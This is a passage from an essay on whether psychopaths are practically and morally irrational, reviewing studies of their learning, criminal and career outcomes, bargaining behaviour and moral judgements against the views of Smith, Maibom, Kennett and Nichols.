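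These errors count against the view that psychopaths overlook punishment only because they are chasing a reward, since no reward was available when both objects lost points. Blair's explanation fits the errors better, but it does not obviously explain why psychopaths perform normally when a task involves only punishments.

Jurjako and Malatesti do not choose between the two explanations, because both place the problem in how psychopaths take in information rather than how they act on it. This is fairly clear for Newman's explanation, in which the player doesn't notice that he has started losing, but less clear for Blair's. A participant who chooses the raccoon reads that he has lost 800 points. If he remembers this but the raccoon still does not feel like a bad choice, he has the information and lacks only the feeling, unlike the colour-blind woman, who cannot see the red square at all.

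Blair's participants had ten values to remember, so a man without the usual feelings may have forgotten some of them. Nobody asked them during the task which objects they thought were worse. If they knew which were worse and still chose badly, the comparison with colour-blindness would fail.

### Pauses and running totals

Psychopaths also do much better at the card game after small changes in the procedure. When the screen shows players their running total and they have to pause before each choice, psychopaths decide when to quit as sensibly as other people do. In some passive avoidance tasks, they do as well as the comparison group when the experimenter makes avoiding punishment an explicit part of the goal.

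Psychopaths seem more like a driver with good eyesight who does not check his mirror than like a colour-blind woman, who would not see red even if she paused. The information is available to the driver if he looks, and we would normally say that he is able to look.

Jurjako and Malatesti anticipate this objection. They accept for the sake of argument that a means may be available to someone who could have become aware of it. If the man with the glass of petrol knows that the barman is his worst enemy, he could have suspected that something was wrong with his drink, so perhaps he was irrational not to. But they think that what someone could have noticed depends on his abilities. We should not call a blind woman irrational for missing something that she would have seen if a surgeon had cured her. In their view, a psychopath who has to pause and look at his total is similarly in a different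 situation from one who does not, because he is using deliberate attention, whereas the original task depended on his attention shifting automatically.

This seems right about a single game. Other players pause because a loss catches their attention. If a loss doesn't catch a psychopath's attention, nothing prompts him to pause, and he can't decide to look for something he doesn't know he is missing. But the comparison with a cured blind woman is too generous to him. The surgeon gives her an ability she didn't have, whereas the experimenter only gets the psychopath to use one he already has.

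### Missing the same cost again and again

A person who has this problem for years gets many chances to learn about it. A woman with a poor memory is not irrational if she forgets one appointment. But if she has missed ten, knows that she forgets them, cares about keeping them and still won't write them down, we would probably call her irrational, because she now knows that she needs a diary, even though her memory is no worse.

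One of Maibom's own requirements applies here: a rational person wills the means that are available and also tries to make means available when they are not. A gambler who knows that he never notices when his luck has turned can decide beforehand to play no more than 50 cards, or ask a friend to keep count. If he wants to keep his money and does neither, he violates this requirement, even if he fails to notice each loss. Jurjako and Malatesti agree that this is a requirement of practical reason, but they point out that the learning tasks were not designed to test it. In most of them, the participant cannot bring a friend or a diary, and the session may last less than half an hour.

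Even so, a psychopath's weakness might itself keep him from learning about it. If he attends only to what he is pursuing, he may never connect his losses with one another. This excuse is more plausible for small losses than for large ones. A prisoner does not need to notice a subtle cue to know that he is in prison, and he has plenty of time to think about it when he is not pursuing a reward. So an attention problem that excuses errors in the card game may not excuse repeating the same mistake for years. Whether psychopaths' lives show such a history is a separate question, and it bears on Kennett's claim that they do not grasp what it is to have an end.

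### Asking people what they know

Jurjako and Malatesti suggest testing this directly by having psychopaths say what they are thinking while they do the tasks. Edmund Rolls and his colleagues recorded such remarks in 1994 from patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, as in acquired sociopathy. When the rule was reversed, patients often said things like "they've switched!" Some told themselves what to do next but still went on making the wrong choice. These patients knew the means to their end and did not use it. They are much better examples of the failure Maibom has in mind than people who do not notice the change.

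It would be risky to assume that psychopaths are like these brain-damaged patients. Both groups do badly at reversal tasks, and some researchers think this brain region also works abnormally in psychopaths. But the patients are aggressive mostly when something frustrates or threatens them, whereas psychopaths are also known for using violence to get what they want.

The psychologist Inti Brazil and his colleagues measured the brain's electrical responses to mistakes. An early response can occur without the person noticing the mistake, while a later one normally accompanies conscious recognition. In violent offenders with psychopathy, the early response appeared normal, but the later one was weaker, and they were less aware of their errors. This supports Jurjako and Malatesti because it suggests that the offenders' brains register mistakes but the offenders can't use that information deliberately.

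In another of Brazil's experiments, psychopathic offenders adapted to a change of rule as well as other people when nobody had told them there was anything to learn, but they did worse when they were told to look for a pattern. This is surprising, because making psychopaths stop and think improved their performance in the card game. Jurjako and Malatesti suggest that deliberate learning depends on recognising one's errors, which the offenders were bad at. Perhaps a running total helps because it shows them their errors.

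*Causal inference and cognitive-behavioral integration deficits drive stable variation* (Zeng, Park and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment close to the test that the dispute needs, though not with psychopaths. The researchers gave 267 people from 24 countries a task in which some choices led to punishment, and later told them which choices those were. One group had already worked this out and was avoiding the punished choices. A second group had not worked it out but changed their behaviour once they were told. A third group kept making the punished choices even after being told.

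Jurjako and Malatesti's reply would apply to people who stop once they know the cost, because they lacked only information, but not to people who persist even then, at least if they cared about the punishment. We do not know how many psychopaths would fall into each group. The improvement with pauses and running totals suggests that many would stop, but a similar experiment with prisoners would be better evidence.

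### Separating what people learn from what they choose

A score cannot reveal whether someone chose badly because he had the wrong expectations or because he ignored the right ones. Researchers have recently tried to separate these by fitting mathematical models to people's choices. In a simple model of learning, a person expects some outcome from each option and adjusts that expectation after every result:

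new expectation = old expectation + learning rate × (result − old expectation)

Suppose two players each expect to lose 10 points but lose nothing. The player with a learning rate of 0.3 will expect to lose 7 points next time, while the player with a learning rate of 0.1 will expect to lose 9. The second player learns more slowly that he can avoid a loss, but neither has failed to act on what he believes.

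*The Effect of Reduced Learning Ability on Avoidance in Psychopathy* (Oba, Katahira and Ohira, 2019) reports this kind of slow learning in Japanese students with strong psychopathic traits. When trying to avoid losses, students with stronger traits adjusted their expectations less after better-than-expected results, but they scored as well as everyone else. A person may therefore learn in an unusual way and be no worse at getting what he wants.

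*Dissecting how psychopathic traits are linked to learning in different contexts* (Driessen, Diaconescu and colleagues, 2025) used a more elaborate model, in which people also learn how quickly their surroundings are changing. If a usually honest friend misleads you once, you should change your opinion of him only slightly, but if he has recently become unpredictable, you should give more weight to whether each new piece of advice turns out right.

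The researchers asked 86 Dutch adults to predict whether a card would be blue or green in each of 160 rounds. Before each prediction, participants saw a video of an adviser holding up one of the colours. The adviser was sometimes helpful and sometimes misleading, and the odds of each colour changed during the task. After each prediction, participants bet between one and ten points on it, and their points affected how much money they earned.

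People with stronger antisocial traits took less account of how quickly the adviser was changing when they updated their opinion of him. The researchers found no such relation for the colours of the cards. The correlation was only −0.235, so antisocial traits accounted for about 6 per cent of the variation between people. The participants were young adults who had described their own traits in a questionnaire, not prisoners with a diagnosis. Still, the result does not support the idea that people with psychopathic traits are bad at means-end reasoning in general, since the difference appeared only when they were learning about another person.

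*Exploring when to exploit* (Atanassova, Oosterman and colleagues, 2025) points out that most studies of this kind offer people only two options, which is much simpler than everyday life. A man who chooses well between two cards may still choose badly when he has to think of the options himself.

In both models, the difference lies in how people revise their expectations, which fits Jurjako and Malatesti's claim that the problem is one of information. But this also suggests another criticism of psychopaths. If someone keeps getting evidence that a choice leads to losses and barely changes his mind, we may want to call his beliefs irrational even if he acts sensibly on them. This criticism is fair only if the odds have really changed. When the odds are stable, a low learning rate is an advantage because it stops a person from overreacting to bad luck.

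A psychopath who does not realise how his choices harm him is also not fully rational by Smith's standard. But this helps a rationalist only if the same fault explains his lack of moral concern. Blair's study of the ten objects gives slight evidence of a connection. The men who made the most errors when choosing between two losses tended to score higher on both parts of the PCL-R, and the emotional and interpersonal part predicted errors just as well by itself.

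Maibom could take this as a sign that people are reckless and callous for the same reason, that they pay too little attention to the bad consequences of their actions, while Blair could say that both traits come from a lack of feeling. Their explanations predict different things about a psychopath who has noticed that his victim is in pain. If he was callous only because he had not been paying attention, he should now begin to care.

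## How well psychopaths do in work, prison and bargaining

A half-hour card game is weak evidence of how well someone runs their life. The LessWrong commenter who offered sociopaths as a counterexample to convergence assumed that they can be good at achieving their goals, while Kennett thinks they are bad at it. Criminal records, careers and bargaining games are all relevant to this disagreement, but much of this evidence makes psychopaths look either worse or better at achieving their goals than they are.

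### Trouble with the law

In *The Criminal Psychopath*, Kiehl and Hoffman (2011) estimate that about 93 per cent of adult male psychopaths in the United States are in prison or jail, or on parole or probation. If the figure is right, nearly all of these men have failed to avoid criminal punishment, which they presumably wanted to avoid.

Kiehl and Hoffman's estimates, which don't come from a direct count, imply that about 93 per cent of psychopathic American men are in the correctional system. They took psychopaths to be about 1 per cent of American men, or roughly 1,150,000, and 16 per cent of the 6,720,000 men in the correctional system, or roughly 1,075,000. Dividing the second number by the first gives 93 per cent.

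The answer depends heavily on both percentages, and other researchers' estimates differ. According to EBSCO, a 2021 meta-analysis put psychopathy at 1.2 per cent of the general population when measured with the PCL-R. *Psychopathy to Altruism* gives the same 16 per cent for male prisoners in the United States but only about 8 per cent for those in England and Wales. *Is it good to be bad?* cites estimates of 20 to 30 per cent for prisoners and 1 to 3 per cent for the whole population. Kiehl and Hoffman's calculation gives the following results with some of these figures.

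| Psychopaths among all men | Psychopaths among men in the system | Share of psychopaths who are in the system |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 16% | 93% |
| 1.2% | 16% | 78% |
| 1% | 8% | 47% |
| 3% | 20% | 39% |
| 1% | 30% | 175% |

Some of these percentages include women or come from other countries, so I would not treat any row as a better estimate than the original. But a method that can give 175 per cent is too imprecise to support a figure like 93 per cent. The method also applies a rate found among prisoners to men on probation, many of whom have committed lesser offences.

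M. E. Thomas, an American lawyer who has written a memoir about being diagnosed with psychopathy, complains about statistics of this kind in Clearer Thinking's *A conversation with a sociopath* (2024). She told a psychologist who linked psychopathy to violence that she could pick figures showing that psychopaths commit 116 per cent of violent crime. Thomas obviously has a personal stake, but she is right that such calculations can be badly wrong.

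Psychopathic men get into much more trouble than other men in every row. Even in the row that gives 39 per cent, they would be about eight times as likely as other men to be in the system. Kiehl and Hoffman estimate that psychopaths are 20 to 25 times as likely as other people to be in prison.

Individual cases suggest how some psychopaths come to do badly. Hare's party-goer risked years in prison by robbing a petrol station for beer because he didn't want to walk home for his wallet. Ted Bundy, whose justification of his crimes impressed Zavaliy, had studied law and insisted on conducting much of his own defence at his 1979 murder trial in Florida. Shortly before the trial, he had backed out of an agreement to plead guilty that would have spared his life, and the state executed him ten years later. Writers retell these stories because they are striking, so we can't infer from them how often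 psychopaths behave like this, but Bundy's case does show that an articulate man can manage his own affairs disastrously.

Arrest counts may understate how well frequent offenders avoid getting caught. A man arrested ten times for a hundred burglaries has been caught more often than a man arrested once for two, but for a smaller share of his crimes. Aharoni and Kiehl (2013), in *Evading Justice*, therefore measured the proportion of their crimes that criminals get away with. They interviewed 307 inmates in confidence about 24 kinds of crime. The inmates with moderate to high psychopathy scores had got away with the largest share, particularly of violent crimes.

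This is only limited support for the idea of the competent psychopath. Aharoni and Kiehl relied on the inmates' own accounts, though they adjusted for the tendency to give flattering answers. They also found that emotional traits, such as callousness, were associated with getting away with less crime, and antisocial traits with getting away with more. *Psychopathic personality traits and the successful criminal* reports that people with strong psychopathic traits commit more crimes and are arrested more often, and that the traits generally bring no advantage in avoiding arrest.

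### Careers and intelligence

Much of the evidence about psychopaths in business comes from *Corporate Psychopathy* (Babiak, Neumann and Hare, 2010), a study of 203 American managers and executives whose companies had chosen them for management training. Eight of them, or 3.9 per cent, scored at least 30 on the PCL-R, compared with perhaps 1 per cent of the general population. With so few cases, the true rate among such managers could easily be anywhere from 2 to 8 per cent. The sample was also not random, so the study shows that some psychopaths hold good jobs but not that psychopathy helped them get those jobs.

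Colleagues and superiors rated the high scorers well for communication, creativity and strategic thinking, but badly for teamwork, management skills and accomplishments. Their companies had nevertheless judged them worth training. If someone wants promotion and doesn't care whether his department runs well, he has succeeded by his own standard.

Larger studies suggest that psychopathic traits make very little difference to who becomes a leader or how well they lead. *Shall We Serve the Dark Lords?* (Landay, Harms and Credé, 2019) combined 92 samples and found a correlation of about 0.07 between psychopathic tendencies and becoming a leader. With a correlation of this size, about 52 out of 100 people with above-average psychopathic tendencies will be above average at rising to leadership, compared with 50 if there were no correlation. The correlation with being an effective leader was about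 −0.04, so about 49 of the 100 will be above average at leading.

Psychopaths are not paid more either. In *Do Bad Guys Get Ahead or Fall Behind?*, Spurk, Keller and Hirschi (2016) surveyed 793 people early in their careers in Germany. Those with stronger psychopathic traits had lower salaries, were less likely to be in leadership positions and were less satisfied with their careers. By contrast, people high in Machiavellianism, a cynical and calculating attitude towards others, were more likely to be in leadership positions. Hume's knave is probably more like them than like a typical psychopath, since he is patient and chooses his opportunities carefully. In *Hedge Fund Managers With Psychopathic Tendencies Make for Worse Investors*, Ten Brinke, Kish and Keltner (2018) rated 101 managers from recorded interviews and found that the more psychopathic ones had earned lower returns.

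Few of the people in these career studies would meet the threshold for a diagnosis of psychopathy. Mild psychopathic traits might affect a career differently from severe ones, so we cannot infer from these studies how people above that threshold would do in business.

In a meta-analysis, *Untangling Intelligence, Psychopathy, Antisocial Personality Disorder, and Conduct Problems*, Sánchez de Ribera, Kavish and colleagues (2019) found a correlation of about −0.07 between psychopathy and intelligence. On an IQ test with an average of 100, we would expect someone more psychopathic than 84 per cent of people to score about 99. O'Boyle, Forsyth and colleagues (2013) also found no support for the "evil genius" in an earlier meta-analysis, although Cleckley wrote of his patient's "sharp intelligence" and films have made the brilliant psychopath a cliché.

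A difference of one IQ point is far too small to explain why psychopaths are so much more likely to be in prison, and low general intelligence doesn't explain their other troubles either. This makes them better test cases for rationalism than they would be if they were unintelligent, but people of normal intelligence can still plan badly.

### Cheating a partner once and cheating him repeatedly

Games with money or points at stake let researchers compare people who face the same choice. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate. Suppose two traders exchange sealed parcels. If both deal honestly, each earns $3. If both cheat, each earns $1. If only one cheats, the cheat earns $5 and the honest trader earns nothing. Each trader earns more by cheating, whatever the other does, but both earn more if neither cheats than if both do.

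In *Diminished Cooperativeness of Psychopaths in a Prisoner's Dilemma Game Yields Higher Rewards* (2008), Mokros, Menner and colleagues compared how psychopathic patients from secure hospitals and healthy people played a prisoner's dilemma game. The patients cooperated less and earned more than the healthy people.

The advantage may disappear outside the laboratory, where people who have been cheated can retaliate. Suppose that once a trader cheats his partner, the partner never deals honestly with him again. If the trader is always honest, he earns $30 over ten exchanges. If he cheats from the start, he earns $5 the first time and $1 each time after that, for a total of $14. He could earn $50 by finding a new victim for every exchange, but he would have to keep moving to places where nobody has heard of him.

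When the exchanges have no fixed end, the better policy depends on how much the trader cares about the future. Let *d* be what a dollar from the next exchange is worth to him now, so that a man with a *d* of 0.9 values it at 90 cents. The two policies are worth:

honest dealing: 3 + 3d + 3d² + … = 3 ÷ (1 − d)

cheating: 5 + d + d² + … = 5 + d ÷ (1 − d)

Honesty is worth more than cheating only if *d* is above 0.5. For a man with a *d* of 0.9, honest dealing is worth $30 and cheating $14. For a man with a *d* of 0.3, honest dealing is worth about $4.30 and cheating about $5.40. Cheating is therefore foolish for the first man but sensible for the second, and we cannot tell which of them a cheat resembles just by watching him ruin a good partnership.

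### Turning down money

The ultimatum game tests a different skill, putting up with an insult for the sake of money. As *Mediating role of attenuated physiological arousal* explains, one player proposes how to divide a sum and the other accepts or rejects it. If the second player rejects it, neither gets anything. Someone who wanted only money would accept $2 out of $10, but people often reject such offers out of anger. We might expect a psychopath to take the $2 without getting angry.

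Koenigs, Kruepke and Newman (2010) found almost the opposite. *A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Decision-Making in Offender Populations* reports that they gave the game to 47 male prisoners and divided the psychopaths among them by anxiety level. Those with little anxiety accepted fewer unfair offers than the anxious psychopaths or the prisoners who weren't psychopaths. These men best fit the popular idea of a cold calculator, yet they gave up money to stop someone else getting more. Patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex behave similarly.

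Other studies had different results. According to *The Role of Self-Blaming Moral Emotions in Major Depression*, Osumi and Ohira found that people with strong psychopathic tendencies accepted more unfair offers than others did. Radke, Brazil and colleagues (2013), in *Unfair offers, unfair offenders?*, compared 18 psychopathic offenders with 14 other offenders and 18 healthy people. The psychopathic offenders played much like the healthy people, while the other offenders behaved unusually. *Social preferences and psychopathy in a sample of male prisoners* found no relation between PCL-R scores and play in several games, including the ultimatum game, but with only 35 participants it could easily have missed one. Because the results conflict and the groups were so small, I don't think we can say that psychopaths are either better or worse than other people at this kind of bargaining.

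Thomas's account of herself shows how one person might behave in both ways. She calls the psychopath "the economic rational actor", who will reliably do whatever his incentives favour. But she makes an exception for the "gray rage" that comes over her when someone without authority over her tries to assert it. A worker in the Washington metro once told her off for walking down a broken escalator. She followed him, imagining that she would choke him, until she lost him in the crowd. He was over six feet tall and she is five foot four, and she now thinks the idea was ridiculous. A low offer from a stranger may provoke a similar rage in some psychopaths and make them want to punish him more than they want the money.

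### What the checklist and the prisons leave out

Using the PCL-R to find out whether psychopaths succeed in life is partly circular. Seven of its items record imprudence or trouble with the law: impulsivity, irresponsibility, poor control of behaviour, unrealistic goals, juvenile delinquency, revoked release and a variety of crimes. If high scorers turn out to be reckless and have criminal records, that is partly because the test counts those things towards the score.

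A man who has no conscience but plans carefully and has never been arrested can score at most 26 of the 40 points on the usual test for psychopathy. He gets full marks on the eight items about manner and feeling, but loses 14 points by scoring zero on the seven about imprudence and crime. The maximum of 26 assumes full marks on everything else, including promiscuity and living off others. Clinicians may leave out the item about conditional release if he has never been on it and scale up the rest, but this raises his maximum only to about 27. In North America, he would not count as a psychopath. The argument against rationalism depends on cases like his, which the test comes close to excluding by definition.

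Prison samples add to the distortion because they contain only people who were caught. Thomas points out that Hare developed his checklist with Canadian prisoners, who are likely to be unusually impulsive. In her view, psychopaths vary widely in conscientiousness, and this may determine whether they act on their impulses. The conscientious ones are harder to find because they don't end up in the prisons where researchers look.

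Ishikawa, Raine and colleagues (2001) recruited psychopathic men from temporary employment agencies in Los Angeles for *Autonomic Stress Reactivity and Executive Functions in Successful and Unsuccessful Criminal Psychopaths From the Community*. They compared 13 who had committed crimes without being convicted with 16 who had been convicted. The unconvicted men did better than both the convicted men and a comparison group of ordinary men on a card-sorting test of planning and mental flexibility. This supports the suspicion that prison studies have underrated how well some psychopaths reason.

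When the researchers asked the men to prepare a speech about their own faults, the hearts of the unconvicted psychopaths sped up more than those of the other groups. These men may have reasoned well partly because they felt more, which would fit Damasio's view that feelings guide decisions. But a man could be very anxious about himself and have no sympathy for other people, so the finding helps sentimentalists less than it first appears to. Thirteen men are also too few to settle much.

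### Whether it is irrational not to care about one's future

Suppose we corrected for all this and still found that psychopaths tend to lose their jobs, friends and freedom. Their lives would have gone badly by most people's standards, but perhaps not by their own. For example, a man who cares only about tonight has achieved his goals if he enjoys tonight, even if he spends next year in prison.

Hume would not call the trader with a *d* of 0.3 unreasonable, because he thought it was not contrary to reason even to prefer a lesser good of our own to a greater one. The trader's preferences are also consistent, since he discounts the future steeply but at a constant rate. He does not contradict himself when he cheats, and learning the mathematics would not help him do better by his own standards.

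Derek Parfit thought that some patterns of concern are irrational even when they are consistent. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), he imagines a man who cares about his pains in the normal way, except that he doesn't care at all about pain on future Tuesdays. He would choose agony on Tuesday over a slight ache on Wednesday, though he knows that the agony will hurt just as much on a Tuesday and that he will mind it then. Most people agree that something is wrong with his thinking, although he has made no mistake about how to get what he wants. A man who ignores next year is less peculiar, since nearly everyone cares somewhat more about what is near. But if he is irrational too, it must be because the future gives him reasons whether or not he cares about it.

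A Humean can defend the psychopath's rationality by saying that he has unusual goals, but then can't also cite psychopaths as people who look after their interests well. A rationalist who condemns the psychopath's imprudence has to accept that reason can criticise a person's ends. The rationalist will welcome this, because reason might then be able to criticise callousness too. But prison statistics haven't established that reason can criticise ends, because they record what happened to these men without showing what they had reason to want.

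Evidence about their goals would help more. A man who really doesn't care about next year should not plan for it, take precautions, or regret what he did last year. Someone who decides in January to start saving in March, then spends all his money in March despite learning nothing new, has abandoned his own plan and not just followed an odd preference. Kennett's case would be much stronger if psychopaths regularly did this. The prisoner Levy describes, who dreamed of surgery and flying, is hard to classify because it is unclear whether he ever made a plan.

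Thomas evidently cares about her future, though she says she lacks a good sense of what is harmful to her. She used to cut herself often in the kitchen, so she uses a plastic safety knife. She lives near a railway line and knows that her attention wanders, so she talks herself across the tracks, counting down the distance and reminding herself to look both ways. She thus meets Maibom's requirement that a rational person make the means to her ends available when they are not, since she has noticed a weakness and arranged her life around it. She was less successful with people. At college she resolved to be a perfect friend so that she would stop losing friends, but she could not keep it up.

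Spencer Greenberg, who interviewed her, has watched many interviews with sociopaths and describes a similar pattern. Some said they used to do whatever suited them at the moment, and every few years they lost their friends and their job and had to start again. They concluded that this was bad for them and adopted rules. One tried never to lie, because lying destroyed relationships even though it brought short-term advantages. These are self-reports, and Thomas doubts that such rules usually last. But if they are accurate, these sociopaths corrected a serious mistake about how to get what they wanted, and began to treat people better as a result. According to Greenberg, they still did not think lying was wrong.

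## Whether psychopaths can tell right from wrong

The reformed sociopaths in Greenberg's account, who still saw nothing wrong with lying, may have understood what other people mean by "wrong" and disagreed about lying, or they may never have grasped the idea. The answer matters to Nichols and Prinz, whose arguments require psychopaths' moral judgements to be abnormal or missing, and to critics of Smith, whose arguments require those judgements to be sincere. Psychologists have mostly tried to find out by asking psychopaths questions, but the answers may be unreliable because pathological lying adds to a person's score on the psychopathy checklist.

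### Blair's patients

In the 1995 study that Nichols and Prinz rely on, Blair used the moral/conventional task, which psychologists had designed for children. Participants hear about someone breaking a rule and answer questions such as whether the act would be acceptable if an authority allowed it. As Levy explains, children as young as three say that talking in class is fine if the teacher permits it but that pulling someone's hair is not. Blair expected psychopaths to treat pulling hair like talking in class, as something wrong only because of a rule. Instead, they tended to say that both would be wrong even if the teacher allowed them.

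Sackris points out that this result comes from a small sample. Blair tested ten psychopaths, all white men held at a treatment facility, and only six of them failed to draw the usual distinction. Blair scored them from their files and left out four of the 20 checklist items. Their adjusted average was 31.6, so some may have scored below the usual threshold of 30.

The men may have given strict answers to look good, hoping this would help them get out. But a man who knew the usual answers could have made a good impression by giving those. A defender of Blair can say that the men did not know which offences called for strictness, so they were strict about all of them. Or they may have known and thought strictness was safer. Blair also reported that the psychopaths were less likely to mention the victim's pain when they explained why an act was wrong. This is harder to explain as faking, since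 talking about victims would have looked good too.

Even taken at face value, the result does not fit Nichols's argument very well. Blair's psychopaths gave the same answer about hitting as Nichols's three-year-olds, and their unusual answers were about talking in class. Nichols can reply that someone who says the same thing about every rule has not recognised anything special about hurting people, but that is a subtler failure than not knowing that hurting people is wrong.

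It is unclear how well the result has held up. According to Sackris, every later attempt to replicate it failed. But *Impact of Psychopathy on Moral Judgments about Causing Fear and Physical Harm* (Cardinale and Marsh, 2015) cites several studies in which psychopathy did affect the distinction, along with others that found no clear relationship.

### A task that strictness cannot pass

In *Can psychopathic offenders discern moral wrongs?* (2012), Aharoni, Sinnott-Armstrong and Kiehl changed the task to deal with faking. Blair's participants could rate each offence separately, so they could call every one a serious moral wrong. Aharoni and his colleagues defined the two categories beforehand and made participants choose between them. If half the acts on such a list are moral wrongs, a man who calls them all moral gets only half of them right, and he has to tell the two kinds apart to do well.

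One study compared 109 prisoners with varying degrees of psychopathy with healthy people outside prison. The prisoners' total psychopathy scores did not predict how well they did. Some parts of the score were related to performance, but so was IQ.

This is much better evidence than Blair's, from a sample about ten times as large. It is good evidence against a large deficit but not against a small one, because with 109 people, researchers will usually detect a correlation of 0.3 but will miss one of 0.15 more than half the time.

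However, the new format also lets a prisoner sort the acts correctly if he knows how other people classify them, even if he disagrees. Even Cleckley's morally colour-blind patient might have passed. The result therefore shows that psychopaths know how other people distinguish morality from convention, which Blair's study had put in doubt, but not that they make the distinction themselves.

### Sacrificing one person to save several

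Other researchers have used moral dilemmas. People disagree about these, so psychopaths have no obviously respectable answer to copy. In the best-known dilemma, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a track where it will kill one. In another version, the only way to stop the trolley is to push a heavy man off a footbridge in front of it. Most people find it more acceptable to divert the trolley than to push the man, although either action kills one person and saves five. If an emotional reaction makes people unwilling to push him, people who feel little emotion should be more willing.

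Two studies of prisoners and forensic patients seemed to conflict on whether psychopaths can tell right from wrong. Cima, Tonnaer and Hauser (2010) found that psychopathic offenders judged moral dilemmas much like other offenders and healthy people did, and concluded that psychopaths know right from wrong but don't care. Koenigs and colleagues (2012) found that psychopathic prisoners were more willing to accept sacrifices that required no direct physical harm, such as diverting the trolley. Those with little anxiety were also more willing to accept sacrifices like pushing the man.

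The apparent disagreement may come from small samples. *Do Psychopathic Individuals Possess a Misaligned Moral Compass?* (Marshall, Watts and Lilienfeld, 2016) lists the correlation between psychopathy and accepting the sacrifice as 0.02 in Cima's study of 32 offenders and 0.33 in Koenigs's study of 48. With samples this small, the true correlation could plausibly lie anywhere from about −0.33 to 0.37 in the first study and from about 0.05 to 0.56 in the second. A true correlation of 0.2 would fit both.

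Tassy, Deruelle and colleagues (2013), in *High levels of psychopathic traits alters moral choice but not moral judgment*, suggest a different explanation. Cima had asked whether it was moral to make the sacrifice, while Koenigs had asked participants whether they would make it. Tassy and colleagues therefore asked 102 French university students, 91 of them women, both kinds of question. In one of their ten moral dilemmas, deadly fumes are spreading towards 53 hospital patients, and the ventilation system can divert them to a room where one patient is asleep. The students said whether it was acceptable to divert the fumes and whether they would do it.

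Students with stronger psychopathic traits were more likely to say they would make the sacrifice, but no more likely to call it acceptable. The callous and manipulative traits accounted for this greater willingness, not the impulsive ones. Students who scored ten points higher on the questionnaire's scale for those traits, a difference of nearly two standard deviations, had about 1.5 times the odds of choosing the sacrifice.

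If this is right, psychopathic traits affect what people are willing to do more than what they think is right. But the evidence is weak. The relation between total psychopathy and choice was barely significant (p = 0.048), and it may be about the same size as the relation with judgement, which wasn't significant. The results therefore don't establish that psychopathy affects choice more than judgement. The participants were also students who had described their own personalities, and few of them can have been close to a clinical diagnosis.

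### Caring about outcomes or not minding the harm

Another weakness of these dilemmas is that someone may agree to push the man off the bridge either because he cares a great deal about saving five lives or because he doesn't mind killing someone. In *Beyond Trolleyology*, Gawronski and Ng (2024) think the second explanation is more likely for people with psychopathic traits. They also note that saving more lives normally requires action, so someone who prefers acting to doing nothing will appear to care more about the number of lives saved.

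They describe a method, the CNI model, that separates these possibilities by using four versions of each dilemma. In one of their examples, a hospital director can give a foreign student a drug that will stop a virus from spreading but will kill her. In the first version the virus kills children and old people, and in the second it causes only stomach cramps. In the other two versions, the student will die of the virus unless the director sends her home for treatment, which may spread it. Again, the virus is deadly to others in one version and causes cramps in the other.

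A director who cared only about consequences would give the drug when the virus was deadly and send the student home when it wasn't. One who cared only about the norms against killing and for helping would never give the drug and always send her home. One who preferred not to get involved would do nothing in all four versions.

The model assumes that a person answers according to consequences with probability C. If she does not, she follows the norm with probability N, and if she does neither, she chooses inaction with probability I. Her chance of giving the drug is then:

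if the virus is deadly: C + (1 − C)(1 − N)(1 − I)

if the virus causes cramps: (1 − C)(1 − N)(1 − I)

Suppose one woman has a C of 0.5, an N of 0.6 and an I of 0.5, and another has a C of 0.2, an N of 0 and an I of 0.5. Both have a 60 per cent chance of giving the drug when the virus is deadly, so we could not tell them apart using the usual kind of dilemma. When the virus only causes cramps, the first has a 10 per cent chance of giving it and the second a 40 per cent chance. The second woman's willingness to make the original sacrifice does not come from greater concern for saving lives, and she is much more willing to kill someone for almost no benefit.

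People with psychopathic traits seem to be more like her. In *Psychopathy and Moral-Dilemma Judgment*, Luke, Neumann and Gawronski (2022) applied the model to 443 people in a preregistered study, meaning they committed to a plan before collecting data. People higher in psychopathy were less sensitive to norms, but psychopathy had no reliable relation to sensitivity to consequences. Dolan (2023), in *New scientific findings provide a deeper understanding of how psychopathic traits influence moral decisions*, reports a similar result, along with a greater readiness to act.

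These results count against the idea that psychopaths are unusually clear-headed utilitarians, but it is less clear what they imply about psychopaths' moral judgements. The question in the hospital dilemma is "Would you give the student the medication?", which Tassy would class as a question about choice. A person might see that killing the student for the sake of some stomach cramps is wrong and still say she would do it. Gawronski and Ng report that researchers have used the model with students, military cadets, local volunteers and online workers, so it may also be risky to apply the results to psychopaths in prison.

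### Frightening people

Cardinale and Marsh think researchers have been asking psychopaths about the wrong kind of harm. Most of the dilemmas used to test them concern physical injury, and anyone can learn that injuring people is against the rules. Seeing what is wrong with frightening someone may depend more on understanding how fear feels, and psychopaths are bad at recognising fear in other people's faces and voices.

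In the first experiment, 40 people from Georgetown University and the surrounding area rated how acceptable it would be to say various things to someone. People with stronger psychopathic traits were more tolerant of frightening remarks such as "You better watch your back", with a correlation of 0.35. Psychopathic traits were not significantly related to how much weight people gave to harm in a standard questionnaire about moral concerns. A second experiment, with 39 people, used eight situations, each in four versions where the victim suffered physical harm, fear, both or neither. Psychopathic traits again affected judgements about causing fear much more than those about causing physical harm.

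These are small samples of ordinary people, and a correlation of 0.35 among 40 of them could easily reflect a true one of 0.1 or 0.6. But the findings suggest why someone might make unusual moral judgements without any special difficulty with morality. People with stronger traits were less likely to say that frightening remarks would frighten them, and this statistically accounted for their greater tolerance of them. Cardinale and Marsh quote a psychopathic sex offender who said of fear, "I've been frightened myself, and it wasn't unpleasant."

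This man might agree that it is wrong to make people suffer but sincerely believe that frightening them doesn't make them suffer. His mistake would then be about fear. Similarly, a person who thinks that fish feel no pain may see nothing wrong with letting one die slowly on a hook. A rationalist like Smith would welcome this explanation, since the man would lack a relevant true belief. But it covers only some wrongs, and would not explain why a psychopath steals from someone who will never be frightened or hurt.

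### How large the difference is

The meta-analysis by Marshall and colleagues, which covers 4,376 participants in 27 samples, gives the best overall estimate. It combines studies of dilemmas like the trolley case with studies of moral reasoning in the tradition of psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg, who was more interested in people's reasons than in their answers. If asked whether a man should steal a drug to save his dying wife, for instance, someone who worried only about going to prison would count as reasoning at a lower level than someone who appealed to the value of life. A positive correlation in the meta-analysis means that participants higher in psychopathy tended to be more willing to sacrifice people or to reason at a less advanced level.

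| Studies | Correlation with psychopathy | Samples |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.14 | 27 |
| Dilemmas | 0.16 | 17 |
| Moral reasoning | 0.10 | 11 |
| Published | 0.18 | 20 |
| Unpublished | 0.03 | 7 |

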